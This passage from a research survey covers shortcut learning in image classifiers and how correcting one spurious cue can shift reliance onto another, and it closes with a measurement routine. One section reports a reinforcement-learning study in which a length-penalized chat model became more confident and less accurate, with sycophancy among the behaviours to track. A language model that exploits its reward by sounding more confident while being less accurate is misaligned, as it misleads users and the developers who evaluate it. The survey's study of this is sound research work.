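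*z*(*x*) = Σ<sub>d</sub> *P*(*d* | *x*) *z*<sub>d</sub>(*x*)

Here *d* is a type of edit, *z*<sub>d</sub> is the output of the last layer for that type and *z* is the combined output. The researchers give each type of edit its own last layer because the edits can conflict, as when stylization makes a watermark more visible. They also stop the edit classifier from changing the shared features, so that they don't encode the cues.

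On ImageNet, the edits were random watermarks, stylization and new backgrounds. Every method in this comparison retrained only the last layer or layers of a pretrained ResNet-50, using a mix of edited and original pictures. The background column uses Xiao and colleagues' test, which compares backgrounds from the same class with random ones. All columns after the first are in points, and lower is better.

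| Edits in training | ImageNet accuracy | Loss with watermark | Gain on cartons | Loss on stylized pictures | Loss on art and drawings | Background drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 5.2 |
| Watermarks | 76.3% | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 56.2 | 5.3 |
| Stylization | 75.9% | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 5.7 |
| New backgrounds | 76.0% | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 4.7 |
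| All three, one last layer | 76.0% | 6.7 | 18 | 66.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 |
| All three, last-layer ensemble | 76.3% | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 3.8 |

Each edit clearly reduced reliance on the shortcut it targeted, but the evidence that it increased reliance on others is weak. Background and stylization edits both increased the gain on cartons by three pictures, and new backgrounds slightly reduced the overall loss from the watermark. New backgrounds can't remove the watermark, since it usually lies over the carton itself, but that doesn't show that they strengthen its effect.

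The ensemble reduced every loss compared with standard training. It also did better than a single last layer trained on all three edits, except on art and drawings, where the single layer lost 52.6 points and the ensemble lost 54.9. The edit classifier may recognize program-made stylization more easily than real paintings, in which case it would choose the right last layer less often on natural changes.

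On UrbanCars, the ensemble achieved the small drops shown earlier by training the whole network. With fixed features, the drop when both cues were uncommon was 43.3 points instead of 5.9, so most of the benefit there seems to come from learning better features from the edited pictures. The edits required masks of the car and the object, but no cue labels.

The method works only on shortcuts that developers know about. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may amplify unknown ones, and recommend finding and interpreting shortcuts before correcting them.

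### Later results with several cues

In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the UrbanCars experiment with fixed CLIP features. They made 256 pairs of pictures that differed only in the background and 256 that differed only in the object, then found the directions in which the features of each pair differed most. They removed those directions from the features of all pictures before training a linear classifier.

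| Pairs | Accuracy, uncommon background | Accuracy, uncommon object | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| Background changes | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| Object changes | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |
| Half of each | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |

Background pairs lowered accuracy on uncommon objects by 7.6 points, as in the earlier study, but object pairs raised accuracy on uncommon backgrounds by 8.5 points. Correcting one shortcut therefore doesn't always worsen the other. This may be because CLIP represents stop signs and alleys partly through a shared direction for "city", so removing that direction weakens both cues. The mixture gave the best worst-group accuracy with the same number of pairs, but its advantage shrank when the validation data was more similar to the training data.

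Other methods have reduced the failure on UrbanCars without using edited pictures. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a worst-group accuracy of 71.6%. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 80.0%, with an average of 96.3%, so no group is more than 16.3 points below the average. This rules out a collapse like the standard network's, but the drop for uncommon objects could still have grown from 11.2 points, and separate measurements for each cue are needed to find out whether it did.

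In *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) train a separate encoder for each known cue, then penalize the main network for using what those encoders detect. One task is to predict sex from photographs in which lipstick and heavy makeup are both cues. These two probably overlap a great deal, as in the linear example with a positive correlation, so correcting only one could shift reliance to the other. They report worst-group accuracy up to 8% higher than with earlier methods, but the method needs labels for every cue during training.

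Generic augmentation can also shift a model from one cue to another. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) examines classifiers that identify which dataset a photograph came from. When blur and color changes hid compression and color artifacts, the classifiers relied on differences in resolution instead. The researchers expect that hiding resolution would make the classifiers rely on another superficial cue, such as image shape.

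*SwordBench* (2026) adapts the watermark test for CLIP and two other pretrained image models. It trains classifiers on images watermarked with their class names, which makes the classifiers sensitive to watermarks. The benchmark therefore tests methods for removing a shortcut, but it can't show whether these models would have learned one from ordinary data.

### Shorter answers and more confident ones

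Language models can replace one exploited feature with another in the same way. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, using reinforcement learning with a reward that penalized length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

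A simple model shows how this could happen even if the reward for confidence stays the same. Suppose length and confidence have a normal distribution in the original model's answers, and training maximizes reward minus *β* times the usual penalty for departing from that model. The average confidence then changes by

(*w*<sub>conf</sub> × variance of confidence + *w*<sub>len</sub> × covariance) / *β*

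where the *w* terms are the reward's weights on the two features. Hedging takes extra words, so the covariance is probably negative. The table uses a covariance of −0.5, a confidence weight of 0.5, and 1 for *β* and both variances.

| Weight on length | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| −1 | −1.25 | +1 |

Penalizing length raises confidence here because shorter answers contain fewer hedges. The penalty would not affect confidence if length and confidence were uncorrelated, and would lower it if they were positively correlated. Lamparth and colleagues describe their result as optimization pressure moving to another feature of the reward. Some of the increase in confidence may instead occur directly because shorter answers leave less room for qualifications.

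Checking the reward model alone could miss this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that subtracting a feature's estimated linear contribution from the reward leaves the weights on the other measured features unchanged on the data used for the estimate. They also prove that no score computed on such fixed data can always distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the bias to another feature. To tell these apart, developers have to measure several features in the answers the trained model writes. None of the 30 published mitigation studies they surveyed reported enough evidence to do this.

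### Measuring every known cue before and after

These results suggest a routine for any change to the training data, the loss or the reward:

1. List the known cues, including those the change isn't meant to affect.
2. For each cue, build test examples in which only that cue is uncommon, and another set in which all of them are.
3. Test the model on the same examples before and after the change, and report every result.
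4. If accuracy falls where one cue is uncommon, check whether reliance on that cue has grown or another cue has stopped helping.

For language tasks, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a starting list of shortcuts, including particular words, overlap between two texts, the position of the answer and writing style. It also reports that larger language models are not generally less prone to shortcuts.

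The fourth step requires a more direct measure of reliance. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) compare a classifier's score for its chosen label on an original picture with its score after one cue is removed. On UrbanCars, they can remove or replace the background or the co-occurring object while leaving the car unchanged. Retraining can change the overall scale of the scores, so it would help to divide the effect of changing a cue by the effect of changing the car. In the linear example, this ratio is the relative weight in the table, which cannot be determined from accuracy alone.

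The test sets also have to be large enough to detect a change in accuracy. With 50 pictures, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so classifying three more or three fewer pictures correctly means little. With 1,000 pictures, the margin is about 3 points. Testing on the same pictures before and after augmentation reduces the uncertainty, and repeating the training shows how much the results vary between runs.

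For models trained on a reward, Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction with at least two starting models, either by training them or by selecting the highest-scoring of several answers. Developers should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. These tests can still miss a cue that nobody has listed, which is a reason to include data from a new source. The watermark in ImageNet went unnoticed for years, partly because it lay over the cartons, so maps of the image regions the network relied on seemed to show that it was using the right object.
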